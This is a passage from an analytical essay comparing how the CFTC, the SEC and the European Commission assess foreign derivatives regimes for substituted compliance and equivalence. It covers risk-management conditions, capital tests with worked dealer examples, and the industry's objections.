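One detail in the Australian notice supports the second reading. The CFTC found that Australian law required an independent risk-management unit, one of the four elements it considered critical. But the provision it cited applied only to banks with permission to use their own models for market risk. Other banks had to meet a weaker requirement, adequate separation of duties. Australia's banking supervisor was then drafting a standard that would have required an operationally independent risk function, but the CFTC said the draft was not relevant to its determination. The finding may still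 have been right in practice if all five registered Australian dealers used their own models.

### Relying on the applicant's account

The CFTC wrote that it would "generally rely on an applicant's description" of foreign law. It treated each application as a representation that the description was accurate and complete and that the laws were in force.

Some of those applicants were the firms that wanted relief. The Australian Bankers Association applied for Australia. The CFTC's *Comparability Determination for Japan* (2013) names four applicants on Japan's entity-level rules: Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ and the local arms of Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Only Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ applied on transaction-level rules. Canada's application came from its bankers' association, five banks and the national bank supervisor, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Comparability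 Determination for Canada Notice Posted in Federal Register*. Leaving Switzerland aside, public authorities applied by themselves only in the EU and Hong Kong.

As safeguards, the CFTC gave the relevant foreign regulators a chance to correct the description and warned that a finding based on an inaccurate description might not be valid. But that warning put much of the risk on dealers, who could learn that following the foreign rule had not satisfied the US one.

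MiFID is an EU directive, so each member state had to write it into national law. The CFTC compared its rules with the directive and also relied on the applicants' assurance that every member state where a dealer would use the finding had adopted the directive without any material change. It did not compare its rules with the laws of France, Germany or the United Kingdom, where some of the dealers were based.

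The applicants' statements seem to have decided one finding. A US rule gives dealers that belong to a clearinghouse eight duties, including running stress tests every week, monitoring risk limits during the day and overnight, and testing their credit lines every year. The EU applicants, the European Commission and ESMA, put forward general provisions on risk management. They stated that these would oblige a clearing member to do all eight things, which they listed in the same words as the US rule. The CFTC noted that the EU standards were less specific but accepted them "pursuant to the statements of the applicants". For Hong Kong, the CFTC found the general risk-management rules comparable to its own, but it declined to consider the clearing-member rule because it saw no local law to compare. The EU's rules were also general, but its applicants had stated what those rules would require of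 clearing members.

The CFTC gave little attention to supervision and enforcement. They are two of the four factors in the guidance, but the four-part sequence does not include them. In the EU notice, the CFTC cited supervisors' legal powers to inspect firms and obtain documents, but gave no figures on how often they used those powers or on penalties. It was still negotiating the supervisory arrangements in December, and it cautioned that they would not override foreign secrecy laws.

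### The vote

The commissioners approved the EU notice three to one. Chairman Gary Gensler and commissioners Bart Chilton and Mark Wetjen wrote that they had carefully reviewed each foreign provision submitted and compared its "intended outcome" with the CFTC's own objectives. They presented the entity-level findings as broad and as proof that the regulatory systems were comparable. The word "intended" is accurate, because they compared the provisions' aims rather than their measured effects.

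Scott O'Malia dissented from all the notices, although he supported the individual findings they did make. He objected that the CFTC had taken "a narrow rule-by-rule approach" after a group of derivatives regulators that included the CFTC had agreed on flexible, outcomes-based assessments by broad category. His example was Japan, where the CFTC accepted some paragraphs of the documentation rule and not others. He also accused the majority of picking out foreign rules identical to US ones and making no determination where the comparison was harder.

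O'Malia was right that the CFTC compared regimes rule by rule, and it sometimes went paragraph by paragraph. His charge that it accepted only identical rules is less convincing, because it was often generous in judging individual rules. For example, it accepted the EU provisions on position limits and clearing members, though both were very different from the US rules.

O'Malia's complaints about process are harder to answer. The full commission had received the foreign regulators' comments on the drafts only a few days before the vote. He wanted to extend the exemption and vote on the supervisory arrangements at the same time as the findings. With more time, the commission might have better explained why some gaps mattered and others did not, but dealers would also have stayed exempt from the US rules for longer.

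### The court case and later rules

O'Malia's other objection was legal. Congress had applied the swap provisions abroad only to activities that have a "direct and significant" connection with, or effect on, US commerce, and he argued that the CFTC had never properly explained when activities meet that test. Three financial trade associations had already sued over the guidance and the application of the swap rules abroad. In *SIFMA v. CFTC* (2014), a federal district court in Washington ruled for the CFTC on most points. It held that the statute itself made the rules apply abroad, and it treated the guidance largely as a non-binding statement of policy. The court sent several rules back because the CFTC had not adequately considered the costs and benefits of applying them overseas, but left them in force. The case was about how far US law extends, so the court did not rule on whether the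 December findings were sound.

The CFTC continued to compare foreign regimes in small parts when it turned to margin for uncleared swaps. Its 2016 cross-border margin rule provides for findings on separate elements of a regime, and the CFTC issued a determination on Japan's requirements in September 2016. A 2019 determination found Australia's margin rules "comparable in outcome" and attached no material conditions that would require partial compliance with US rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Register CFTC Makes Comparability Determination for Australian Margin Rules*. Comparing regimes in small parts therefore need not produce a list of exceptions. The capital orders of 2024 and 2026 filled another gap left in 2013.

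In 2020 the CFTC adopted a binding cross-border rule that replaced much of the guidance on swap dealers. Firms, trade associations and foreign regulators can still apply, and the CFTC can still attach conditions. Under the new test, which is the main change, the CFTC may make a comparability finding if foreign standards are comparable to a US requirement or group of requirements, or would produce comparable outcomes. The standards no longer have to be as comprehensive as the US ones. Because the test covers groups of requirements, the CFTC can let one foreign rule offset another, which it had not done in 2013. It may still consider supervision, enforcement and cooperation between regulators, among other factors. The rule left the 2013 determinations in force.

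## The SEC's whole-regime assessments and conditional orders

The SEC issued its first order on a foreign swaps regime seven years after the CFTC's determinations. The SEC says it took a "holistic approach" that looks at regulatory outcomes rather than insisting on "requirement-by-requirement similarity", which is the method ESMA and others had asked the CFTC to use. The resulting orders accept European law on generous terms, but they also make much of it enforceable by the SEC, which the banks had not wanted.

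### What rule 3a71-6 allows

The SEC adopted rule 3a71-6 in April 2016 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main US statute on securities markets and dealers. The rule at first covered business conduct, supervision of staff and chief compliance officers. Two months later the SEC (2016) added trade acknowledgment and verification, in which two parties exchange documents to confirm what they agreed. The SEC expanded the rule more in 2019. It added recordkeeping, reporting and notification (SEC, 2019) and, in separate releases that year, capital, margin, portfolio reconciliation and compression, and written trading documentation.

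Only non-US firms can use the rule, and some US requirements always apply to them directly. These include the antifraud provisions, and the SEC noted when it proposed the UK order that this covers general ones such as rule 10b-5. Firms must also follow US law on reporting trades, keeping customers' assets separate, and dealing with customers who don't meet the statutory test for eligible participants (in practice, most individuals and small businesses). US registration requirements apply too, because registering brings a foreign dealer under the SEC's authority.

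The rule allows the SEC to make a finding only if it decides that the foreign requirements are comparable. The SEC can consider any factors it thinks appropriate, and the rule names two: the scope and objectives of the foreign requirements, and the effectiveness of the foreign authority's supervision together with the enforcement authority it has "exercised". The word "exercised" points to what the foreign authority has done as well as to its legal powers. Unlike the CFTC's 2013 test, the rule does not require foreign rules to be "as comprehensive as" the US ones.

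The SEC must also have a cooperation agreement with the foreign authority. An authority that applies must give "adequate assurances" that no law or policy would stop its firms from giving the SEC prompt access to their books or admitting SEC inspectors. Firms that apply for themselves supply a certification and a legal opinion instead. The CFTC made its 2013 findings while it was still negotiating such agreements, but under the SEC's orders, a dealer can't rely on a finding until the agreement is in place.

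For each subject, the rule lists what the SEC "intends to consider", in varying detail. For dealers' capital, the SEC considers whether the foreign rules are designed to help keep firms safe and sound in a comparable manner. For trade acknowledgments, it looks at what information the parties must provide, how, and by when. For records, it considers details as specific as accounting standards and format. The last two lists nearly break a US rule into its elements, as a rule-by-rule assessor would.

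Applicants also had to compare foreign law with US law. The SEC's staff published questions on how foreign requirements compared with US ones in five categories, according to Patel's *SEC Staff Provides Guidance on Requirements for Substituted Compliance Applications*. A holistic assessor needs this comparison as much as any other assessor does. The holistic method is distinctive in how the assessor treats the differences found.

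### Five countries in ten months

The series began with the SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance in Connection with Certain Requirements* (2020) for Germany. Dealers had to register with the SEC by 1 November 2021, and the last orders came ten days earlier.

| Date | Country | Applicant | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2020 | Germany | BaFin, the financial regulator | Risk control, internal supervision and compliance, counterparty protection, books and records |
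| 23 July 2021 | France | AMF and ACPR, the securities and banking regulators | The same areas, plus capital and margin |
| 30 July 2021 | United Kingdom | Financial Conduct Authority | The same areas as France |
| 8 October 2021 | Switzerland | UBS and Credit Suisse | Risk control, internal supervision and compliance, records and reporting |
| 22 October 2021 | Spain | CNMV, the securities regulator | The same areas as the first German order |
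| 22 October 2021 | Germany (restated) | BaFin | Capital and margin added |

The capital and margin findings apply only to dealers that have no US banking regulator. The SEC (2021) amended the French and UK orders on the day it restated the German order, to keep the three consistent.

The SEC has added no countries since 2021. Its *Substituted Compliance Application* page lists five countries and has no entries after that year. The later items among its *Other Substituted Compliance Orders and Staff Statements* concern the filing of financial reports and notices.

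Public authorities applied to the SEC for four of the five countries. For the fifth, Switzerland, the SEC (2021) acted on an application from the two largest banks. By contrast, banks and their associations had made many of the applications to the CFTC.

A dealer that wants to rely on an order must notify the SEC. According to the SEC's *Substituted Compliance Notices*, 22 firms had done so by January 2026. Eight of them are European arms of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Bank of America, so the orders help American banking groups as well as foreign ones.

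### Risk management in the French order

The SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance in Connection with Certain Requirements* (2021) for France most clearly shows the result of judging a regime as a whole. The US requirement on internal risk management is short, and says that a dealer must have "robust and professional risk management systems" adequate for its day-to-day business, with corresponding written policies and procedures.

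EU law on the same subject is long and spread across several statutes. Besides MiFID, these include the Capital Requirements Directive and its companion regulation, which govern banks' financial soundness, and the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), the EU's main law on derivatives. The SEC proposed to let a dealer comply with the listed EU provisions instead of the US requirement, provided the dealer was subject to them.

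SIFMA (2021), a trade association for brokers, investment banks and asset managers, objected in January 2021 that the SEC was imposing "an expansive range of detailed and prescriptive requirements" in exchange for a single high-level duty. It proposed a much shorter list.

| EU provisions | SIFMA's position, January 2021 | Final order, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity of service and outsourcing risk (MiFID) | Keep | Kept |
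| Internal controls and internal audit (regulation under MiFID) | Keep | Kept |
| Procedures for exchanging collateral (standards under EMIR) | Keep | Kept |
| Compliance function (regulation under MiFID) | Remove, because it concerns compliance and not risk | Kept |
| Nine articles on particular risks, such as market, liquidity and leverage risk (Capital Requirements Directive) | Remove | Kept |
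| Governance, conflicts of interest and senior staff pay (several statutes) | Not in the proposal | Added |

By May, SIFMA also wanted to remove some of the provisions it had previously been willing to keep. The SEC dropped one French article, which imposed no obligations on firms, and added many others.

SIFMA also made the technical point that the French and German authorities had cited the nine articles on particular risks in support of a different US rule, on risk systems connected with capital. The SEC replied that the applicants' reason for citing a provision didn't matter, because the right comparison was generally between whole regimes.

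The SEC gave the same answer to the main objection. It had compared the US requirements as a whole with the French and EU requirements as a whole, so the conditions had to include every requirement that supported its finding. It would contradict this holistic approach to "excise relevant requirements" and leave only those that most resembled the US rule. A full list would also make clear to firms what they had to follow.

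This argument has some merit, because an assessor who finds that a foreign regime achieves a purpose through forty provisions has not shown that ten of them would be enough. SIFMA's short list looks a lot like what a rule-by-rule assessor would have produced, and that assessor could have found a match quickly because the US rule has so few elements.

But the SEC went further and concluded that failing to comply with *any* of the listed provisions would be inconsistent with the US duty. This doesn't follow from its reasoning, because the provisions may together be enough to meet the duty without each being necessary. A bank that breaks an EU rule on senior staff pay can still have robust and professional risk management, and the SEC doesn't require a dealer that follows the US requirement directly to comply with the listed EU provisions.

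The SEC did remove unnecessary requirements from another part of the same order, on trade acknowledgments. It had proposed to require compliance with both MiFID and EMIR. After SIFMA argued that EMIR was sufficient by itself, the SEC asked for comments a second time and removed the MiFID provisions, which it found duplicative and not needed to achieve the purpose of the US rule. It kept an EMIR provision on reporting unconfirmed trades to the authorities each month, which has no counterpart in the US rule, calling it "an inseparable part" of the EU framework. Judging the regime as a whole therefore didn't prevent the SEC from shortening a list of required provisions, though it chose not to do so for risk management.

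A practical problem with branches seems to have changed the SEC's mind on trade acknowledgments. Under EU law, the country where a bank provides a service supervises some of the bank's MiFID duties, but the SEC would accept supervision only by the French authorities, with whom it had an agreement. SIFMA warned of an "untenable patchwork" in which a French bank could use the order at home but would have to follow the US rule on trading documentation when it provided services in the 26 other member states. Relying on EMIR alone avoided this problem because EMIR's duties apply to the whole firm under one supervisor.

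### EU breaches under US law

Because the dealer remains subject to US law, a breach of one of the listed foreign provisions can also violate the US requirement. SIFMA asked the SEC to limit this exposure by assuring firms that they would not violate US law if their home regulator had found no breach and their conduct would have satisfied the US rule. It also asked the SEC not to examine firms for compliance with EU or French law. SIFMA argued that the SEC should trust the French supervisors, whom it had just judged to be effective, and that the SEC lacked the expertise to interpret foreign law.

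The SEC refused both requests. It expected to take foreign regulators' views into account, but it would decide for itself whether a firm had met the conditions. US law makes this hard to avoid, because the dealer is an SEC registrant and the question is whether it has violated a US statute. The result is still odd, because the SEC could read a French provision more strictly than the French authority that enforces it and penalise a bank for conduct that its home supervisor had accepted.

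SIFMA also pointed out that making an EU provision a condition widens what registering firms must certify. A senior officer of each firm has to certify that the firm has policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of US securities law, and those policies then have to cover the EU provision too.

The SEC replied to SIFMA in October 2021 that substituted compliance is optional and that a firm could avoid the conditions by following the US rule instead. For risk management, this is a real alternative because the US rule specifies little. A bank might reasonably decide that one broad US duty carries less legal risk than dozens of precise European ones, even though it must still obey the European ones at home.

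Gibson Dunn's *SEC and Security-Based Swap Substituted Compliance* (2025) tells clients that SEC examiners now check whether firms comply with the orders, and it refers to a "first-in-kind" enforcement action.

### What the conditions do

Many of the conditions are meant to ensure that the foreign rule applies to the trade in question, not to fix weaknesses in foreign law.

Suppose a French dealer sells a credit default swap to an American investment fund. EMIR requires a dealer to confirm its trades with "financial" and "non-financial" counterparties, but its definitions of both refer to businesses established in the EU, so the fund is neither. If the SEC accepted EMIR in place of the US rule, the dealer could argue that neither law required it to confirm this trade. The order therefore requires the dealer to treat the fund as if it were an EU counterparty. SIFMA asked for an exception for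 bodies that EMIR exempts, such as multilateral development banks, but the SEC declined because the relevant US requirements contain no such exemption.

Another condition covers agents, such as an investment manager trading on behalf of a fund. Banks often treat the manager as their client, but the order requires a dealer to treat the fund as its client under MiFID if the fund is the counterparty to whom it owes duties under US law. Otherwise the dealer would be performing the French duty for the manager in place of a US duty owed to the fund.

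The SEC used the same technique for supervision. The AMF sorts investment firms into four tiers and gives the first tier the most attention. It told SEC staff that it would put every firm using substituted compliance in that tier. The SEC wrote first-tier status into the definition of who may use the order, so if the AMF moved a firm to a lower tier, the firm could no longer use it.

Other conditions fill gaps in the foreign rules. Dealers have to send the SEC the reports on valuation disputes that they already send to their own authorities, and the three orders that cover capital add an extra condition on capital. In some cases the SEC kept the US rule instead, as with certain insolvency disclosures to US counterparties.

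Letting firms choose which requirements to substitute can create gaps. SIFMA had asked the SEC to let firms substitute individual recordkeeping and notification requirements. A dealer could then have followed EU capital rules but kept the US rule on reporting a capital shortfall. The US notice concerns a shortfall under US capital rules, which the dealer would no longer be following, and the dealer would not have had to send the SEC copies of its EU notices. The SEC might never have learned that the dealer was short of capital. The SEC therefore linked certain choices, so that a dealer using EU capital rules must also use the substituted notice requirement.

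### Better Markets' objection

The advocacy group Better Markets, by contrast, thought the orders were too lenient. In a letter of May 2021, which the SEC quotes, it argued that if a regulator needs to attach conditions, the foreign regime has failed the test. It said the SEC was writing "ad hoc, custom-made rules to supplement inadequate rules of other jurisdictions". Better Markets also wanted the SEC to approve a regime only on evidence that it would produce "substantially similar" outcomes, and only if approval helped protect the US financial system.

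The SEC replied that its rule expressly allows conditional findings and that many of the conditions only ensure that the foreign law applies. It conceded that others are meant to make the outcomes comparable.

The objection is weak against the first sort of condition. Requiring a French dealer to treat an American fund as an EU counterparty doesn't imply a fault in EMIR, which was written for Europe. The objection is stronger against the gap-filling conditions, where the SEC has found that French law plus an extra duty is comparable, not that French law alone is. The difference may not matter to the people the US rule protects, provided firms comply with both parts, but it does matter to anyone who reads the order as a judgment of French regulation. It also raises the question of how large a gap a regulator may fill before it is in effect writing the foreign rule itself, and the SEC set no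 limit.

The SEC's reply on evidence was less satisfying. It said its assessments reflected a close reading of the foreign requirements and careful consideration of regulatory outcomes, and that this met the demand for a "robust, evidence-based analysis". But its discussion of internal risk management describes what each EU article covers and gives no data on how well French dealers have managed their risks. Like the CFTC, the SEC had compared objectives and required behaviour. Better Markets asked for something closer to the measured effects that Ellig and Shadab had in mind.

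The SEC said it had already taken into account the need to protect the US financial system, along with other aims such as protecting counterparties, when it wrote the US rules. It said its task now was to compare foreign requirements with those rules. The SEC gave Better Markets the same answer in the UK order a week later.

### Looser or stricter than the CFTC?

The SEC was looser than the CFTC when deciding whether foreign law was good enough. It described the outcome for risk control as practices "appropriate to the risks associated with their security-based swap businesses", a test that hardly any developed country's law would fail. Where it noticed differences, it tended to conclude that they did not matter "on balance". The SEC's objectives were broad from the beginning, whereas the CFTC had stated its objectives more precisely and then sometimes broadened them to reach a positive finding.

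The SEC's findings also covered some subjects that the CFTC's did not. The SEC accepted foreign rules on the treatment of counterparties, a subject the CFTC had ruled out, and its French and UK orders cover capital and margin, on which the CFTC made no finding in 2013.

The SEC was stricter about access and supervision. It required agreements with every authority involved, including the European Central Bank, which shares supervision of French banks. It rejected the industry's argument that assurances from the French authorities would be enough. It also demanded copies of the dispute reports, although the CFTC had accepted the same EU rule without them.

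The two agencies distributed the burden of risk management rules differently. The CFTC required dealers to file quarterly reports, a small, definite US duty on top of their European ones. The SEC required no such reports, but its orders were conditional on compliance with a large body of European law. The SEC's approach means less extra work for a well-run bank but more legal risk for one that often breaks minor European rules.

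Part of that contrast comes from the US rules, because the CFTC's risk-management rule is more detailed and so gave foreign law more requirements to match. EU law had also developed between 2013 and 2021. For both reasons, the differences between the orders cannot be attributed to the assessment method alone.

The SEC wrote of regimes "taken as a whole", but it made separate findings on risk management, trade acknowledgment, portfolio reconciliation, compression and trading documentation. A strong EU rule on capital could not make up for a weak one on documentation. The SEC divided records more finely, making 15 separate determinations under a single US rule, partly because SIFMA wanted more choice. It weighed rules together within each subject, which is narrower than "whole regime" suggests but wider than the CFTC's paragraph-by-paragraph findings.

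## Comparing capital rules by calculation

Capital rules produce amounts of money, so an assessor could use one dealer's accounts to calculate the capital it needs under each country's rules and compare the amounts. This seems to avoid arguments about purpose, but someone must first decide what goes into the calculation, and the SEC and the CFTC decided this differently.

### Net liquid assets and risk weights

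A firm's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before creditors do. The main disagreement is over whether to count assets the firm couldn't sell quickly.

The SEC's rule for dealers without a US banking regulator, rule 18a-1, is a net liquid assets test. According to the SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2021) for France, a dealer that uses its own risk models calculates its capital in three steps:

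1. It works out its net worth under US accounting rules.
2. It subtracts assets that are hard to sell, such as property and most unsecured loans, and adds back certain subordinated loans, which rank behind its other debts. At least $100 million must remain.
3. It subtracts "haircuts", which allow for possible falls in the value of its positions. The remainder must exceed $20 million, or a ratio-based amount if that is higher.

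A dealer that passes has more than a dollar of easily sold assets for every dollar it owes to ordinary creditors.

French dealers follow the Basel Committee's standard for banks, which gives each asset a risk weight and requires the firm to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of its total risk-weighted assets. The standard doesn't deduct the hard-to-sell assets that the SEC excludes.

Suppose a dealer has $900 million of liquid assets, a $100 million unsecured loan to a company, and $850 million of debts. Its net worth is $150 million. The SEC's rule deducts the full value of the loan, which leaves $50 million, half the minimum. Under the Basel standard, a loan with a 100 per cent risk weight requires $8 million of capital, which leaves the dealer $142 million to cover its other risks.

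Each method suits the business it was designed for. The SEC wants a failing dealer to be able to pay everyone it owes and close without a formal insolvency proceeding. Banks exist to make loans, so a rule that gave loans no value would make banking impossible.

The two methods also differ on initial margin, the collateral a dealer hands over at the start of a swap. French rules generally require dealers to post it. The Basel standard lets the dealer keep counting it towards capital. The SEC doesn't, because the dealer can't use it for anything else. The SEC makes an exception when an affiliate has lent the dealer the margin and bears the risk of not getting it back.

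### The SEC's extra test for French dealers

The SEC concluded that French capital rules did not produce a comparable outcome without an extra condition. In April 2021 it asked for comments on a draft that would have required enough liquid assets to cover debts due within a year. The final condition, in July, covers all debts, and the SEC called it a "simplified net liquid assets test". It has two parts:

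- liquid assets must exceed total liabilities by at least $100 million
- they must still exceed them by at least $20 million after a deduction equal to risk-weighted assets divided by 12.5

Dividing by 12.5 is the same as taking 8 per cent, so the deduction equals the Basel minimum. The SEC used it as a proxy for its own haircuts, so dealers did not need a second set of risk calculations. It acknowledged that risk-weighted assets also include items such as operational risk, but expected market and credit risk to make up most of the total.

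Two dealers with the same surplus can therefore get different results.

| | Dealer A | Dealer B |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid assets minus total liabilities | $150 million | $150 million |
| Risk-weighted assets | $1.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Deduction (risk-weighted assets ÷ 12.5) | $120 million | $136 million |
| Surplus after deduction | $30 million | $14 million |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

A dealer with a surplus of $150 million can have at most $1.625 billion in risk-weighted assets. For any dealer with more than $1 billion in such assets, the $20 million test is the harder of the two to meet.

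Dealer B may be in good standing at home, since it has at least $150 million of capital and its Basel minimum, before any extra buffers, is $136 million. The SEC's condition in effect requires the Basel minimum plus $20 million, all of it backed by liquid assets. The SEC foresaw that a dealer might meet the Basel standard and still fail this test. French law wouldn't require the dealer to report that failure, so the SEC told dealers to notify it within 24 hours.

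The simplified test looks stricter than the SEC's rule 18a-1 on one point, because it subtracts total liabilities, including qualifying subordinated loans, which the SEC's rule does not subtract.

### Would dealers leave?

The industry objected to the draft in May 2021. SIFMA (2021) wrote that the conditions would force a "speedy and disruptive exit" from the US market and amount to "substituted compliance in name only". Firms would have to reclassify every asset on their balance sheets using a distinction that EU law doesn't make, and the capital rules were due to apply from 6 October. The draft also referred to "haircuts under the Basel capital standard", and SIFMA pointed out that Basel has risk weights, which are different.

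It mainly argued that EU law already achieved the same outcome by other means. Dealers had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of severe stress. From June 2021 they also had to match long-term assets with stable funding, which had to cover the full amount of most unsecured loans with at least a year to run. They ran their own stress tests, which the French authorities reviewed. SIFMA added that these dealers would soon be able to borrow from the European Central Bank on the same terms as banks, access that their American counterparts lacked.

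The SEC accepted that these rules would make dealers hold "significant levels of liquid assets", but replied that they did not impose a net liquid assets test. That is true, but it comes close to treating the SEC's own rule as the outcome. Only a rule that requires more than a dollar of liquid assets for each dollar owed could achieve that outcome. The EU rules have a good claim to be sufficient if the purpose is for a dealer to survive stress and pay its debts. The SEC had been far less exacting about risk management, where it asked only for practices appropriate to a dealer's risks.

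One argument for the narrower reading was that a 30-day stress test depends on assumptions about how much money will flow out, which may prove wrong in a crisis. A dealer whose liquid assets exceed all its debts depends much less on those assumptions.

The SEC used the industry's own evidence to answer the concern that dealers would leave. SIFMA had argued that the condition was unnecessary because dealers held mostly liquid assets, and had supplied a table of six UK dealers' balance sheets. The SEC replied that such firms might then pass without changing much. Its staff found from the accounts of major UK investment firms and one large French firm that liquid assets exceeded liabilities, in most cases by well over $100 million. But the SEC gave no matching figures for risk-weighted assets, which determine the second part of the test, and it conceded that some dealers might leave.

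The final text addressed several of the practical complaints. The SEC defined liquid assets using categories already in dealers' accounts, such as cash, secured lending and trading positions. It rejected SIFMA's proposed alternative, a flat requirement of $100 million in high-quality liquid assets, because the dealers owed many billions.

SIFMA had also asked for a transition period, with simple reporting at first and a decision on any lasting condition in October 2024. The SEC refused, saying that a delay would leave registered dealers operating without a net liquid assets test until the condition applied, which could increase risk in the US market.

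Twenty-two firms had notified the SEC by January 2026, so a general exit is unlikely, though that figure doesn't show how many rely on the capital findings.

The SEC treated margin similarly. French rules exempt some trades between affiliates, and they waive initial margin for financial firms whose groups hold less than €8 billion of uncleared derivatives. US rules are stricter on both points, so the SEC added conditions. It noted that French rules are stricter in other ways, such as by requiring dealers to post initial margin as well as collect it, but it didn't let the stricter rules make up for the looser ones.

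### The CFTC's capital orders

The CFTC finished its own capital rules in 2020, and its Regulation 23.106 lets it accept foreign capital and financial reporting rules in place of all or part of them. The CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2024) for French and German dealers describes the method as "principles-based" and "holistic", and "not a line-by-line evaluation". The regulation covers four main elements:

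- how the foreign rules set minimum capital and allow for market and credit risk
- which kinds of shares and debt count as capital
- what financial reports firms send their regulator
- what warnings they must give when they are in trouble

The CFTC also considers how well the foreign authority can supervise and enforce its rules.

In July 2024 the CFTC published four orders, one each for Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom, and one for France and Germany together. In the French and German order, the CFTC accepted, with conditions, the same EU bank capital rules that the SEC had found insufficient without its extra test.

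A fifth order, in May 2026, covered one firm, Goldman Sachs's Paris swap dealer. The firm was under the EU's bank rules until March 2024, when its French supervisor moved it to a newer regime for smaller investment firms. The 2024 order didn't cover that regime, so the firm applied for a new finding.

Under the investment-firm rules, a dealer's minimum capital is the highest of three amounts: €750,000, a quarter of its previous year's fixed costs, and the sum of several charges called K-factors. One K-factor covers possible losses on trading positions, another covers default by trading partners, and another is a small percentage of daily trading volume. For the Paris dealer, the K-factor sum is the highest of the three amounts and is therefore the minimum.

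US dealers regulated by the CFTC can choose between a net liquid assets method and one modelled on Basel, and dealers whose business is mainly non-financial have a third option. The CFTC (2026) compared the EU rules only with its Basel-style method.

| Element | CFTC's Basel-style method | EU investment-firm rules | CFTC's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | $20 million of common equity | €750,000 | Required $20 million of common equity |
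| Risk-based minimum | 8% of risk-weighted assets | Sum of the K-factors, for this dealer | Comparable |
| Operational and similar risks | Separate minimum of 8% of margin on uncleared swaps | Charges added to the K-factor total | Comparable |
| Subordinated debt | Usually at least one year | At least five years | Comparable |
| Separate liquidity rule | None | Liquid assets of one third of the fixed-cost requirement | "An additional layer of protection" |
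| Routine financial reports | Monthly | Quarterly | Required monthly reports |
| Early warning | Notice if capital drops below 120% of the minimum, or surplus capital falls by 30% | Nothing sufficiently comparable | Required notice of a 30% fall |

The order has 25 conditions, many of them about scope, translation and filing. Because the CFTC has no cooperation agreement with the French supervisor, one condition requires the dealer to tell the CFTC if the supervisor orders it to hold more capital or restrict its business.

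In the liquidity row, the result depends heavily on the benchmark. The EU requirement is small, at about one month of fixed costs, but the CFTC counted it as an extra safeguard because the CFTC's own Basel-style method has no separate liquidity rule. The SEC had found much heavier EU liquidity rules insufficient.

### Where the CFTC used numbers

The CFTC wrote that the two sets of standard risk weights "result in comparable risk charges for comparable exposures". It based this on similarities of design, such as models that estimate losses over ten days at a 99 per cent confidence level, and did not run a sample portfolio through both formulas. It also concluded that new EU methods for market risk, planned for January 2027, would not change its finding.

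The CFTC was strictest where the figures were easiest to compare. The differences between €750,000 and $20 million and between quarterly and monthly both led to conditions. The fixed minimum has little bearing on how much capital this dealer needs, because its K-factors set a higher requirement. The risk-based formulas matter far more, but the CFTC asserted that their results were comparable without publishing a calculation.

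The CFTC also added no condition to address a difference in common equity requirements that simple arithmetic shows. Under its method, common equity, the most dependable kind of capital, must make up at least 6.5 percentage points of the 8 per cent requirement, or about 81 per cent of the required capital. Under the EU rules the share is 56 per cent. If both regimes required $100 million of capital, the CFTC would require about $81 million in common equity and the EU $56 million. The $20 million condition doesn't close that gap.

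### The CFTC's later account of 2013

In 2026, the CFTC defended its method by saying its 2013 guidance had established that it would assess foreign systems "holistically". But in that guidance the CFTC also reserved the right to make findings "on a requirement-by-requirement basis", and it used that right in its December findings. The 2026 description is fair if "holistic" only means taking all relevant factors into account, but it is wrong about the December findings if the word means weighing a body of rules together.

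The 2026 order is more holistic than those findings, particularly in accepting K-factors as a different way to set a risk-based minimum. The CFTC still considered the fixed minimum and the reporting frequency separately.

### What the calculations settled

Some of the SEC's work was easier because capital requirements are expressed in numbers. The SEC could state exactly what it thought French law lacked and write a condition that a dealer can check from its own accounts, which isn't possible with a qualitative standard such as "robust and professional" risk management.

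The calculations didn't settle whether the foreign rules were good enough, because that depended on whether a dealer's capital should include assets it can't sell quickly. Each agency answered that question according to its own rules. The CFTC lets American dealers use a Basel-style method, so it could hardly reject a foreign regime for doing the same. The SEC's rule for these dealers has no such option.

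To test the claim that the risk charges are comparable, the CFTC could calculate the Paris dealer's required capital under both sets of rules on several dates, including some during market stress. But it would still have to choose which of its own methods to use, and a dealer with a large unsecured loan could pass under one and fail under the other.

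## How the European Commission assesses equivalence

Individual EU financial laws contain provisions that let the European Commission, the EU's executive, declare a foreign regime equivalent for a specific purpose. The EU has no general law on equivalence. The Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) puts the number of these provisions at around 40, in 17 laws. A country's regime can therefore be declared equivalent for clearinghouses but not for investment firms.

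### Separate provisions, separate tests

The effect of a positive finding varies greatly between provisions. The examples below come from a European Commission staff paper, *EU equivalence decisions in financial services policy* (2017).

| Area | What a positive finding allows | Countries or territories covered, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting standards | Non-EU companies subject to EU disclosure rules can use their home accounting standards | 5 |
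| Credit rating agencies | Firms in the EU can use ratings from certified agencies in that country | 9 |
| Clearinghouses | EU firms can clear trades there, once ESMA has recognised the clearinghouse | 15 |
| Banks' exposures | EU banks can often hold less capital against claims on institutions there | 23 |
| Investment firms | Firms from that country can serve professional clients across the EU | None |

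Some EU laws have no equivalence provision at all, including those on payments and on UCITS, a common type of retail investment fund.

The usual tests are whether the foreign rules are binding, whether they are effectively supervised, and whether they achieve the same results as EU law. But legislators wrote each equivalence provision separately, and some provisions add tests on professional secrecy, money laundering or tax. The law on managers of alternative funds, such as hedge funds, also requires the Commission to consider whether EU firms have difficulty setting up in the other country.

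EMIR, the EU derivatives law, departs from the usual tests in its provision on clearinghouses. Under Article 25, reproduced in *Recognition of a third-country CCP* (2020), a clearinghouse from outside the EU can serve EU clearing members and trading venues only if ESMA recognises it. ESMA can't do that until the Commission has found the clearinghouse's home country equivalent. ESMA's *Technical Advice on Comparable Compliance under article 25a of EMIR* (2019) sets out the three tests for the country:

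- its clearinghouses are legally bound by rules equivalent to those in Title IV of EMIR
- they are subject to "effective supervision and enforcement" on an ongoing basis
- its law provides "an effective equivalent system for the recognition" of foreign clearinghouses

Title IV contains EMIR's own rules for clearinghouses, on matters such as margin, financial resources and governance. The third test is about how open the country is to foreign clearinghouses, which is weak evidence of how safe its own are. None of the three tests mentions results, but the Commission interprets the word "equivalent" in the first test to include results.

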